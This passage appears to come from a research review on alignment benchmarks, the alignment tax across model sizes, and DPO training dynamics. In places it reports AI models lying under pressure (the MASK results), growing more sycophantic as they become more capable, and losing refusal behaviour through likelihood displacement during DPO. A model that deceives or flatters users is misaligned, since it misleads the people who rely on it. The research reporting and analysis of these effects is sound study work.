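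Other families have the same problem. GPT-Neo, Cerebras and BLOOM supposedly cross over between 1.3 and 1.7 billion parameters, yet their correlations are all about −0.98. OPT's crossover is about the size of its smallest model, so if TruthfulQA had risen with HellaSwag at every later step, the correlation would be positive, not −0.428. Either the coupling in OPT changes sign more than once, or the crossover and the correlation come from different sets of models.

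Much of the evidence for positive coupling above the crossover comes from pooling large models of different families, such as Llama, Falcon and OPT. Pooling could produce a positive correlation even if TruthfulQA scores fell with size within each family, because newer or better-trained families could score higher on both tests. Amin replies that the correlation among models in the positive phase rises from 0.71 to 0.82 after subtracting each family's average. But Amin assigns models to that phase because their coupling is positive, so a positive correlation within families largely follows from the selection.

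Individual coupling values are also uncertain. With 817 questions, a TruthfulQA score of 25 percent has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75/817}$, or about 1.5 points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 2.1 points if their errors are independent, and probably less because both models answer the same questions. If HellaSwag rises by only 5 points, an error of 2 points in the TruthfulQA difference shifts the coupling by 0.4. Noise is unlikely to have produced the steady decline across eight Pythia models, but it can easily change the sign of the coupling between one model and the next.

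The OLMo estimate rests on one such step, from OLMo-1B to OLMo-7B. HellaSwag rises by 13.9 points and TruthfulQA stays at 31.1 percent, so the coupling is 0/13.9, or zero. Amin presents this as independent confirmation that OLMo-1B sits on the boundary. Treating the two scores as independent gives the coupling a standard error of about 0.16, so the true value could easily lie outside the band from −0.1 to 0.1 that Amin uses to define a transition. The step also spans 1 to 7 billion parameters, so it can't show that the boundary is at 1 billion.

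Amin separates negative from positive coupling with a curve through the space of HellaSwag and TruthfulQA scores, and uses OLMo's scores to set the curve's one free constant. OLMo therefore lies on the curve by construction, so its position there doesn't confirm the curve. Amin answers that OLMo's developers knew nothing of the theory and that the curve works for other families. It gives the right sign for 15 of 18 steps in OPT, BLOOM and Cerebras. This is better evidence than OLMo, although the paper doesn't compare the curve with a simple rule such as always guessing a family's more common sign.

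According to Amin, truthfulness declines because narrow models cannot express reasoning and truthfulness together at their output. A model's width is the length of the list of numbers it keeps for each token. When Amin divides both scores by width, the correlation between them becomes strongly positive in all five families tested. But dividing by width can produce a positive correlation even if the scores have no real relation. Suppose HellaSwag rises from 30 to 60 and TruthfulQA falls from 25 to 22 while width grows eightfold. If the starting width counts as 1, the divided HellaSwag score goes from 30 to 7.5 and the divided TruthfulQA score from 25 to 2.75, so the two now fall together.

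Amin acknowledges this risk and relies on a separate test, which compares the model's internal activations on reasoning and truthfulness prompts and does not divide scores. In Pythia-1B, the similarity between the two sets of activations drops from 0.725 to 0.639 at the final step, where the model turns its activations into token probabilities. A wider final step raises it to 0.805. Amin argues that the result also cannot be an artefact of pooling, because it comes from one model on the same prompts.

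However, similar activations are not the same as benchmark scores that rise together. The final step also increased the similarity in Pythia-410M, where the bottleneck was supposedly hurting TruthfulQA performance. The paper also treats Pythia-1B as the crossover in this test, although 1 billion parameters is well below its own interval of 2.9 to 13.4 billion.

In a last experiment, Amin tries to correct the models' answers by steering, which means adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations at one layer. The abstract says steering corrected 60 percent of misaligned outputs, but the results section says it "modifies output" on 60 percent of prompts for Pythia-410M, 30 percent for Pythia-1B and 20 percent for Pythia-2.8B. Amin says every change was an improvement, but reports no grading for truth. In one example, the prompt says that all birds can fly and penguins are birds, and asks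 what follows. The steered model replies that the Antarctic is a paradise for penguins. That is closer to the topic than the original answer, which was about free trade, but it doesn't answer the question.

TruthfulQA scores fell steadily in several older model families, but at least two newer families showed no such fall. Other pairs of tests don't show this conflict. HellaSwag scores mostly rose along with those on ARC, MMLU and WinoGrande, another common-sense test. That fits the original explanation from 2021, because TruthfulQA was the only one of these tests designed to penalize models for imitating popular beliefs. If that explanation is right, training text with fewer misconceptions could explain the exceptions just as well as a change in how abilities interact.

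### How far safety scores track general ability

Like other alignment tests, TruthfulQA may partly measure knowledge. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how far safety benchmarks overlap with general ability. They put 12 ability tests, including MMLU, GSM8K and HellaSwag, on a common scale, then scored each model using the weighted combination of tests that varied most between models (the first principal component). This score captured about 71 percent of the variation among 26 chat models. They then calculated the rank correlation between this score and each safety benchmark.

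The table shows some of their results for chat models. On every benchmark, a higher score means safer behaviour. The last column uses training compute instead of the ability score.

| Benchmark | Correlation with ability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS (recognizing moral norms) | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA, single-answer form | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| MT-Bench (quality of conversation) | 0.79 | 0.80 |
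| BBQ, ambiguous questions (social bias) | −0.37 | −0.18 |
| MACHIAVELLI (harmful choices in text games) | −0.50 | −0.32 |
| Sycophancy (repeating the user's view) | −0.67 | −0.67 |

Ability tests correlated with one another at 0.675 on average, so TruthfulQA tracked general ability at least as closely as a typical ability test did. Sycophancy got worse as models became more capable. A developer who reports only TruthfulQA could therefore present a larger model as more honest. The paper's title refers to this practice.

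TruthfulQA scores also rose with ability among the 27 base models in the study, with a correlation of 0.70. This is compatible with the −0.989 for Pythia, which covers a single family as size increases, whereas the 0.70 compares models from many families that differ in age and training data as well as size. Scores can fall with size within an older family and still be higher in newer, more capable families. Scores also rose more steeply with ability in chat models than in base models, which is consistent with the larger gains from RLHF that Bai and colleagues saw at larger sizes.

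Truthfulness and honesty can also move in opposite directions. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) count a statement as a lie only if it contradicts what the model says when it isn't under pressure to deceive. They first give the model an incentive to answer falsely, such as a request to write a misleading press statement, then ask about the same fact several times in neutral terms to establish its belief. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60).

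That fall needs the same caution as TruthfulQA's. The honesty score is the share of cases without a lie, so a model that evades the question or has no consistent belief counts as honest. Weaker models probably have fewer consistent beliefs to contradict, so some of their apparent honesty may be ignorance. The 27 models also came from five families with different post-training, so the correlation does not isolate the effect of size.

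Later studies have found that some kinds of safety test overlap with ability more than others. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, including open models with 0.5 to 685 billion parameters. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with ability tests than with one another. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with ability was negative.

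On tests of refusal, by contrast, models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, and general ability did not account for this trade-off. Desai and colleagues found the same overall pattern in models released before and after October 2024.

How researchers grade answers can affect benchmark results more than which questions they ask. Desai and colleagues found that two benchmarks ranked models more similarly if both used a language model as judge than if both claimed to measure the same thing. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) tested this by pairing the questions from each of five safety benchmarks with the grading methods of the other four. Across 13 open models, the grading methods caused more variation than the questions did. Rankings agreed fairly well on concrete harms such as fraud, but not on privacy, hate or political campaigning.

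Correlations like these can also change a lot as researchers add models. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied safety tests for AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. With seven models, two of the safety scores seemed to conflict, with a rank correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. A quarter of the random sets of seven drawn from those 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Pythia's eight models are a better sample because they share their training text and differ mainly in size. But many of the families in Amin's paper have six models or fewer, and each family has its own crossover.

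## Does alignment training cost small models more ability than large ones?

In Anthropic's experiments of 2021 and 2022, small models usually lost ability when aligned, while models of 13 billion parameters or more kept theirs or gained a little. OpenAI found nearly the opposite on some reading tests in 2022. Recent studies of models from 1.5 billion parameters up mostly find small losses and no consistent link between the loss and model size. But these studies start from models that have already had some alignment training, so they don't measure any ability lost at that stage.

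### Anthropic's early comparisons

Askell and colleagues first measured how a prompt of example conversations, about 4,600 words long, affected their models' abilities. For HumanEval and QuixBugs, which ask for short Python functions, they used models with extra training on code. With the prompt, the smaller models wrote clearly worse code, while the 13B and 52B models wrote better code. On LAMBADA, the prompt lowered scores a little, with no clear dependence on model size.

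The prompt can't have erased anything the small models had learned, because it doesn't change their parameters. Askell and colleagues think it confused the models. The prompt filled most of their 8,192-token context window. It also came with a new wording of the task, in which a user asks for help with a function and the assistant claims to have tested its answer.

Bai and colleagues then tested RLHF, which does change the parameters. They averaged accuracy over seven tests, including MMLU, HellaSwag, LAMBADA and ARC, each run zero-shot (with only the question) and few-shot (with several solved examples before the question). In zero-shot tests, RLHF lowered the average for the small models and raised it for the 13B and 52B models. In few-shot tests, the two large models scored about the same before and after RLHF. Their zero-shot gain therefore seems to come more from recognizing what kind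 of answer is needed, which solved examples also help with, than from new knowledge.

Bai and colleagues put the change at about 10 billion parameters, but Anthropic's model sizes jump from 2.7 to 13 billion, so it could lie anywhere in between. HumanEval showed the same pattern, but the gap in sizes was even wider because the team left out the 3B code model, on which RLHF was unstable. Even at 52 billion parameters the coding gain was modest, and the original code model did slightly better than the RLHF model when its prompt included a couple of code examples.

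Some features of the experiment may have favoured the large models. Most of the human feedback came from conversations with 52B models, so small models learned from text unlike their own. The multiple-choice questions also listed all the options in the prompt, which tends to raise large models' scores and lower small models' scores. This format was the same before and after RLHF, so it can't cause a loss by itself, but it can change the measured size of a loss.

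### InstructGPT

OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) made a similar comparison. It introduced InstructGPT, a set of GPT-3 models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters trained with RLHF. OpenAI also trained a version of each that continued next-token prediction on pretraining text during RLHF. The table shows how many points zero-shot scores changed from the original GPT-3's.

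| Test | RLHF, 1.3B | RLHF, 6B | RLHF, 175B | With pretraining text, 1.3B | With pretraining text, 6B | With pretraining text, 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | −6.6 | −11.2 | −20.6 | −6.5 | −11.4 | −4.5 |
| DROP (questions that need counting or arithmetic) | −3.0 | −7.6 | −14.5 | −3.0 | −9.3 | −12.3 |
| French to English | −10.8 | −9.8 | −14.8 | −4.9 | −4.6 | −4.6 |
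| HellaSwag | −4.2 | −2.7 | −3.8 | +0.3 | +1.7 | +2.6 |
| SST (is a text positive or negative?) | +22.5 | +20.4 | +2.2 | +22.0 | +28.5 | +0.2 |

On SQuADv2 and DROP, the loss from RLHF alone grew with model size. The SQuADv2 loss also grew as a share of the original score, from 13 percent at 1.3B to 32 percent at 175B, so the larger models' higher starting scores don't fully explain the trend. Less careful tuning may have hurt the 175B model, since OpenAI tried only two learning rates for it, compared with a full range for the smaller models.

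Mixing in pretraining text turned the HellaSwag losses into small gains and cut the translation losses by roughly half or more. On SQuADv2 it helped the 175B model a lot and the smaller ones hardly at all. With solved examples in the prompt, though, these mixed models came within 1.5 points of GPT-3 on SQuADv2 and within 2 points on DROP at every size. Much of the remaining zero-shot loss therefore probably came from how the models phrased their answers. Both tests score answers by their word overlap with a short reference answer, so a correct answer in a full, friendly sentence loses points.

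On SST, the choice of test determined whether RLHF helped or hurt the small 1.3B model. In the zero-shot test, where guessing would score about 50 percent, RLHF raised the model's score from 59.2 to 81.7 percent, an alignment bonus of 22.5 points. In the few-shot test, RLHF lowered the score from 84.2 to 79.4 percent, an alignment tax of 4.8 points.

The size pattern also depends on which stage of training is measured. SFT alone lowered zero-shot SQuADv2 scores by 15.1 points at 1.3B, 12.1 at 6B and 6.6 at 175B. The smallest model lost the most, which matches Anthropic's finding. Subtracting the SFT score drops from the RLHF ones doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the RLHF models started from separately trained SFT models.

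### Perplexity before and after alignment

Few studies report perplexity both before and after alignment training for models under 10 billion parameters. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* reports it for five very small models. Each model went through SFT on 10,000 texts of one kind, then 250 steps of RLHF with PPO. The table shows perplexity before and after the PPO stage.

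| Model | Children's stories | News articles | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 51.4 → 51.2 | 70.3 → 70.5 | 115.1 → 116.7 |
| SmolLM2-135M | 7.0 → 7.4 | 18.8 → 19.2 | 24.4 → 25.1 |
| Pythia-160M | 13.5 → 13.5 | 29.4 → 29.4 | 53.5 → 53.2 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 5.3 → 5.3 | 12.7 → 12.8 | 16.7 → 16.9 |
| Pythia-410M | 6.5 → 7.3 | 16.2 → 17.1 | 25.4 → 27.5 |

Alignment training raised SmolLM2-360M's perplexity by at most about 1 percent, or 0.01 nats per token, with the largest rise on Wikipedia text. Pythia-410M is only slightly larger, but its perplexity rose by 6 to 12 percent, or 0.05 to 0.12 nats per token.

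Within the Pythia family, the largest model lost the most ability, but mainly because the smallest one barely learned anything. Pythia-70M's reward fell slightly on all three kinds of text. Pythia-410M had the biggest gain in reward of any model, on children's stories, and the biggest rise in perplexity. A model that hardly changes in training will keep its abilities, so a low alignment tax means little unless training also raised the model's reward. SmolLM2-360M is more encouraging because its reward on children's stories rose significantly without a visible rise in perplexity.

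These figures exclude any loss during SFT and cover only the kinds of text the models had just been trained on. The paper describes its measure once as perplexity on the models' own continuations and once as perplexity on reference text. Only the second would measure retained ability, since a model can have low perplexity on its own writing even after losing ability.

The clearest size trend in held-out loss comes from ordinary fine-tuning. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) measured how much a model's loss on pretraining text rose after fine-tuning on 300,000 to 30 million tokens of other text. The rise was larger in small models and with more fine-tuning data, even though 1 percent of the training mixture was pretraining text. The paper attributes this to limited capacity, with the new data taking over parameters that the model had used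 for the old data. It did not test preference training, which teaches a model to favour some answers over others and may affect the model differently.

### Why perplexity and accuracy can disagree

Perplexity depends on the exact probability of every token, while a multiple-choice score depends only on which option is most probable. Suppose the next word at some point in a text is "big" 60 percent of the time and "large" 40 percent of the time. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 has an average loss of 0.67 nats there. If preference training shifts the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1, the loss rises to 0.98 nats, which raises perplexity by 37 percent. The model's best guess is still "big", and it is still right 60 percent of the time.

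Preference training often narrows the range of a model's answers. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, sampled ten answers to each question and counted the questions for which all ten meant the same thing. The share was 1.0 percent for the base version of Qwen3-14B and 28.5 percent for the aligned version. It was 5.5 percent for the aligned Llama-3.2-3B and 1.0 percent for Mistral-7B, so the effect varies a lot between model families. In a separate test of each training stage, most of the narrowing came from DPO rather than SFT. Liu calls this narrowing an alignment tax, but a model can give less varied answers and still get just as many right.

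Accuracy can also fall while perplexity stays the same. Perplexity on Wikipedia articles is a poor predictor of whether a model will end its answer to a mathematics problem in the format that a scoring program expects. A few tokens can decide the score, but they have almost no effect on an average over a long text.

### Preference methods at about 3 billion parameters

In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) trained three recent small models with six methods: PPO, GRPO, DPO, KTO, SimPO and ORPO. KTO learns from single answers marked good or bad. SimPO and ORPO are related to DPO but need no frozen copy of the starting model. SimPO averages an answer's log-probability over its length, and ORPO adds a preference term to the SFT loss. The table shows average scores on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that a judge model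 grades out of 10.

| Training | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 4.84 | 6.33 | 7.35 |
| PPO | 4.94 | 6.23 | 7.37 |
| GRPO | 4.69 | 6.36 | 7.35 |
| DPO | 4.70 | 6.45 | 7.39 |
| KTO | 4.70 | 6.31 | 7.28 |
| SimPO | 4.59 | 6.62 | 7.33 |
| ORPO | 4.70 | 2.12 | 5.41 |

No method except ORPO changed any model's score by more than 0.3 points. With ORPO, Llama's scores fell sharply in every category, including from 8.25 to 2.75 in mathematics, while SmolLM3's hardly changed. ORPO doesn't use a frozen reference copy of the model, but that can't be the whole reason for Llama's drop, because SimPO doesn't use one either and gave Llama its best score.

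Some smaller losses don't show up in the averages. SmolLM3's coding score fell from 4.75 to between 3.70 and 4.10 with every method except SimPO, though each category has only a few questions. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), DPO likewise hurt a 4B model much more on some tasks than on others. MT-Bench is an imperfect measure of retained ability because it partly grades the helpfulness that preference training is meant to improve. All three models had been through instruction training before the study.

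### Recent tests across sizes

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared training methods on Qwen2.5 models of 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, using GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. At 1.5 billion parameters, the starting model averaged 59.30 percent on ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, and every trained version stayed within 0.29 points of that. At 7 billion, the methods scored within 0.71 points of one another. Li concludes that the training neither helped nor harmed general ability at either size. However, the training was gentle and limited to math, and it did not teach the models to be helpful or to refuse harmful requests.

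On GSM8K itself, SimPO came last among the preference methods up to 3 billion parameters and first at 7 billion, where it scored 85.8 percent and SFT scored 76.4. Much of this reversal seems to come from the format of the answers, though Li attributes it to scale. Under more lenient marking, SimPO's score at 7 billion drops by 4.9 points and SFT's rises by 3.9, which leaves them less than a point apart. Format had an even larger effect at 3 billion, where the starting model scored 10.7 percent with strict marking and 62.9 percent with lenient.

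Li also tried 20 versions of DPO at 1.5 billion parameters, and none was significantly better than the original. ORPO had the highest average of all, which suggests that its collapse in the study by Sinha and colleagues was due more to the training settings or the data than to the models' small size.

*CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) is the widest recent comparison of model sizes under a fixed training recipe. It compares seven Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama models after the same further training on legal or medical data, using SFT, DPO or both, and measures changes on 28 benchmarks. The models were small (4 billion parameters), medium (8 to 14 billion) or large (70 to 80 billion). Losses differed between families but did not consistently depend on size. SFT caused the largest losses, while DPO caused smaller ones and sometimes restored part of the ability lost to SFT.

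Large models also lost ability. After training on legal data, the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 0.4 percent on a harder version of MMLU but lost 16.4 percent on tests of how well its abilities carry over to other languages. Thede and colleagues also count some changes in behavior as forgetting, such as longer or shorter answers, but these are not losses of ability.

A stable average can hide losses too, if a model forgets some answers and learns others. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, 2025) therefore counts the questions a model got right before training and wrong after it. The count needs a correction for luck, which matters most for small models. A model that guesses at random on four-option questions both before and after training will go from right to wrong on about 19 percent of them (0.25 × 0.75), even though it never knew the answers.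 After this correction, base models trained with SFT or reinforcement learning showed low to moderate forgetting overall, and moderate to large gains in mathematics and logic.

No one seems to have recently repeated Anthropic's 2022 experiment, which put base models from well under 1 billion to well over 10 billion parameters through the same RLHF. The fixed-recipe studies by Li and by Thede and colleagues both start from instruction-tuned models. They are good evidence that a further round of training need not reduce a modern small model's abilities much, but they don't measure how much the first round reduced them.

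### Possible reasons for the early pattern

Bai and colleagues suggested that large models can learn new skills without disturbing old ones, and cited earlier work in which larger models forgot less during further training. The fine-tuning results on pretraining loss support this, and larger models' spare capacity is a natural explanation. But InstructGPT's reading scores are evidence against it as a general rule, because the 175B model's scores fell more than the 1.3B model's.

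Recent small models also fit the capacity explanation poorly. Anthropic trained its 810-million-parameter model on 400 billion tokens, or about 500 per parameter. Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained on 18 trillion, or about 12,000 per parameter, so it should have less spare capacity, yet it lost almost no ability in Li's tests. The comparison is loose because Li's training was much lighter than Anthropic's RLHF, but it doesn't suggest that training a small model on more text makes its abilities easier to lose.

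Better use of prompts explains more of the early evidence. In Askell's coding tests, the small models lost ability and the large ones gained it without any change in their parameters. The large models' gains from RLHF also disappeared in few-shot tests, where solved examples had already shown the original models what to do. Better use of prompts therefore accounts well for the gains at 13 and 52 billion parameters, but less well for the small models' losses after RLHF, since those tests no longer required them to read a 4,600-word prompt.

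Some of those losses may reflect unsuitable training settings. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) tested SmolLM2 models of 135 million, 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters and found that the best settings could differ greatly from those for models of 7 to 8 billion, so every method had to be retuned for the small models. Using one recipe for all sizes is simpler, but it can make small models look fragile if the recipe suits only large ones. A fairer test would tune each size separately and then compare models that had gained equally from the training.

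## Why does ability fall during alignment training, and what reduces the loss?

Alignment training changes parameters that the model also uses for other tasks, so it can damage abilities unrelated to the training examples. Keeping the model close to its starting point limits the damage but usually reduces the alignment gain. In models with 1.8 to 8 billion parameters, blending the old model into the new one at every training step has avoided most of this tradeoff, as has training on a small, carefully chosen set of comparisons.

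### Drift from the starting model

The DPO loss compares two answers to one prompt, and no term in it refers to any other text. For one pair of answers, its gradient is

$$-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,(g_w - g_l)$$

where $m$ is the preferred answer's log-ratio minus the rejected answer's, and $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities. The bracket gives the direction of the change and $\sigma(-\beta m)$ its size, which is 0.5 at the start, about 0.05 when $\beta m$ reaches 3 and about 0.001 when it reaches 7. The changes shrink but never stop, so pairs that the model already ranks correctly go on moving its parameters. The model uses the same parameters to translate or to do arithmetic.

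A KL penalty slows this drift, but it applies only to answers to the training prompts, so it protects other abilities indirectly. In DPO, $\beta$ controls the strength of this penalty. In *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2024) lowered $\beta$ step by step on Alibaba's Qwen1.5-7B, and the model lost basic abilities. Too much drift can also erase the alignment gain. With $\beta$ at 0.001, the model's MT-Bench score for conversation fell to 6.25, below the 6.97 it had before DPO.

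The loss also depends on how long training runs. In their study of RLHF, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B on conversations, then ran ten rounds of rejection sampling with 2,048 prompts per round and 32 answers per prompt. As the reward rose, scores on translation from French and reading comprehension kept falling. Common-sense scores rose at first and then fell, so whether those tests show an alignment bonus or an alignment tax depends on when training stops.

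### Likelihood displacement

Preference training can also lower the probability of the answers it is meant to encourage. The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, so both answers can become less likely while others become more likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. It is benign if the answers that become more likely are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

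They showed this in a very simple setting, where the model reads a statement and replies with one word to say whether it agrees. After a round of SFT on the preferred word, they trained the model with DPO on a single prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred word's probability, in percent, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Trained to prefer | Probability of preferred word | Words that gained |
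|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 96 → 27 | other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 85 → 1 | "Yes", and another form of "No" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 99 → 77 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 65 → 44 | "yes" and "Yeah", and other forms of "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 99 → 3 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 98 → 39 | "Maybe", "No" and "Never", and other forms of "sure" |

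The falls are as large in the 8-billion-parameter model as in the 1-billion-parameter one, so displacement is not limited to very small models. The catastrophic cases all come from pairs whose two members have similar meanings.

The cause lies in how a model chooses its next word. The model stores a list of numbers, or vector, for each word in its vocabulary, and a word's score is the dot product of that vector and the model's internal state. Training on a pair moves the state in the direction of the preferred word's vector minus the rejected word's. Suppose "No" is preferred to "Never", and the vectors are (2, 0) for "No", (3, 1) for "Never" and (−2, 0) for "Yes", where the first number stands for negation and the second for emphasis. The direction is then (−1, −1). If training moves only the internal state, one step in that direction changes the score of "Never" by −4, "No" by −2 and "Yes"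 by +2. The step raises "No" relative to "Never", which lowers the loss, but it also raises "Yes" relative to both.

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score for each pair, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES):

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

Here $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the model's internal states over the preferred and rejected answers. To test the score, they trained all three models on sets of 512 pairs with low, medium or high scores. The preferred answers lost more probability as the score rose, and gained probability with the lowest-scoring pairs. Neither the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other nor the similarity of the final internal states predicted the effect.

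Displacement can undo safety training. Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B, both already instruction-tuned, each wrote two answers to a set of harmful requests. For more than 70 percent of the requests, both answers were refusals. After DPO on these pairs, the refusal rate on the training requests fell from 80.5 to 54.8 percent for Gemma and from 74.4 to 33.4 percent for Llama, with similar falls on new requests. Adding an SFT term for the preferred answers prevented the drop. Training on only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusals further, but keeping more than about 15 percent made them fall again.

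Ren and Sutherland, in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (2025), describe a related process that they call the squeezing effect. When training pushes down an answer that is already unlikely, most of the freed probability goes to the most likely answer, and the other answers become less likely too. Suppose four possible next words have probabilities of 70, 20, 9 and 1 percent, and one training step pushes down the last. The step raises the score of each other word in proportion to its current probability. With a step size of 1, the probabilities become about 80, 14, 6 and 0.2 percent. If the preferred word is one of the middle two, the upward push from DPO may not offset its loss of probability.

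Ren and Sutherland use the effect to explain why running DPO too long on answers from another source can make even the preferred answers less likely. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) also links the effect to models that repeat themselves. Two proposed remedies change the training step. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) lowers the probability of rejected answers less aggressively, and *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses an optimizer that avoids regions where the loss curves sharply.

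### Uneven losses in a 4-billion-parameter model

A model can keep its preferred answers and still lose ability elsewhere. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, the independent researcher Ye Yuan trained Qwen3.5-4B on questions about American company filings. The training combined DPO with a term that preserves the preferred answers:

$$L = -\log\sigma(m) - \lambda\,\ell_\theta(y_w), \qquad m = \beta\,\big[r(y_w) - r(y_l)\big], \qquad \beta = \lambda = 0.5$$

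In this formula, $\ell_\theta(y)$ is an answer's average log-probability per token, and $r(y)$ is how far that average has moved from its value in the starting model. The margin $m$ here already includes $\beta$. Of the 647 pairs, 447 contrast a detailed analysis with a shortened copy that omits the figures and dates. The other 200 contrast the right software tool with a wrong one.

Yuan ran the training with eight random seeds and tested three tasks with 160 questions each. In extraction, the model returns a company's stock symbol, a section of the filing and a date. In JSON calls, it names a tool and its inputs in a structured format, and in routing, it gives each question one of five labels. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

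| Task | Before DPO | After DPO | Change in points | Seeds within 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 97.50 | 96.95 | −0.55 | 8 of 8 |
| JSON calls | 98.75 | 95.23 | −3.52 | 7 of 8 |
| Routing | 93.75 | 63.59 | −30.16 | 0 of 8 |

An ordinary significance test can't show that training did no harm, because a small or noisy study often misses a real loss. Yuan therefore used an equivalence test, which assumes that accuracy changed by at least 5 points and rejects that assumption if the whole 90 percent confidence interval for the change lies between −5 and +5. Yuan chose the 5-point limit, equal to 8 questions out of 160, before the main runs, and required the result to hold both across seeds and across questions.

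Extraction passed, with intervals from −2.07 to 0.98 across seeds and from −1.80 to 0.86 across questions. These intervals rule out a loss of 5 points but not a loss of 1. JSON calls passed across seeds but narrowly failed across questions, where the interval reached −5.31. All 45 errors that training introduced came from 17 of the 160 questions. Routing failed by a wide margin, and its final accuracy ranged from 49 to 77 percent across seeds.

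Most of the apparent loss in extraction partway through training came from the scoring method. Accuracy was 61.6 percent when the scorer required an exact match, but 98.8 percent when it accepted differences of form, such as "1" for "Item 1". The routing errors were real, and at the same point in training about 20 percent of the model's outputs were invented labels, such as "TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2". That share later fell to 11 percent, but the share of valid labels that were wrong rose to 26 percent.

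The margin reached about 7 by the end of training. Since $\beta$ is 0.5, the two answers' shifts from the starting model differed by about 14 nats per token. The preferred answers had barely moved, so nearly all of this difference came from the rejected ones. Their average probability per token fell by a factor of about $e^{14}$, or 1.2 million, which would take a token from a probability of 0.5 to about 0.0000004. These figures come from the 4-bit version of the model used in training. With the same trained changes added to the uncompressed model, the margin was only about 3, which corresponds to a factor of about 400.

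The study can't show whether this suppression caused the drop in routing accuracy, because it has no run without the preserving term and can't separate the effects of the different parts of the training loss. The log-probability of correct answers, which gives a partial clue, fell by 0.15 nats per token on extraction, 1.04 on JSON calls and 1.47 on routing. Accuracy losses followed the same order, but JSON calls lost only about a tenth as much accuracy as routing, even though their drop in log-probability was about 70% as large.

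Yuan suggests that training on long analyses interferes most with a task that needs a single short label. Extraction may also have suffered less because the material was familiar, since at least half of its questions shared a company and section with the filings behind the training pairs. Three tasks are too few to decide between these explanations. The study also changed only 0.034 percent of one model's parameters, used artificial pairs that were easy to tell apart, and did not test helpfulness or refusal. The result is good evidence that an average can hide a severe loss, but the 30-point loss is not an estimate of the usual alignment tax.

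### Penalties, replay and averaging

Lin and colleagues compared the main remedies on OpenLLaMA-3B. Early stopping uses the model saved after an earlier round of training. Weight penalties discourage parameters from moving away from their starting values, measured by the absolute change (L1) or its square (L2). LoRA trains only small added matrices. Distillation here penalizes differences between the new and old models' output probabilities. All of these methods preserved more ability but lowered the reward, so they are best compared at the same reward. On that basis, model averaging preserved more ability than nearly all the others.

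Averaging happens after training is over. It blends the parameters from before RLHF, $\theta_0$, with those from after it, $\theta$:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta$$

For example, a model with two parameters might have values of 0.50 and −0.20 before RLHF and 0.70 and −0.60 after it. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the averaged values are $0.8 \times 0.50 + 0.2 \times 0.70 = 0.54$ and $0.8 \times (-0.20) + 0.2 \times (-0.60) = -0.28$, so the averaged model keeps a fifth of each change. Developers can try many values of $\alpha$ without training again.

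Replay, which mixes pretraining text into alignment training as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, competed more closely with averaging. Lin and colleagues added up to four times as much pretraining text as alignment data. Replay beat averaging on reading comprehension but did worse on common sense and translation. Even the largest amount they added, 1.6 billion tokens, was just over 0.1% of the pretraining text, so it probably contained few examples of some abilities. For models trained with PPO, a stronger KL penalty also reduced forgetting, but less efficiently than averaging.

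Lin and colleagues suggest that blending two models' parameters works because the models rely on partly different features of the text, and the blend can draw on both. They prove that, in a simplified classifier, blending helps more when the two tasks are similar. Early layers handle basic features, such as word meanings, that most tasks share. When the researchers averaged only the first 8 of the model's 26 layers, both the reward and the other abilities improved.

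This led them to a layer-wise version, which divides the model into three parts and gives each its own ratio:

$$\theta^{[k]}_{\text{avg}} = (1-\alpha_k)\,\theta_0^{[k]} + \alpha_k\,\theta^{[k]}$$

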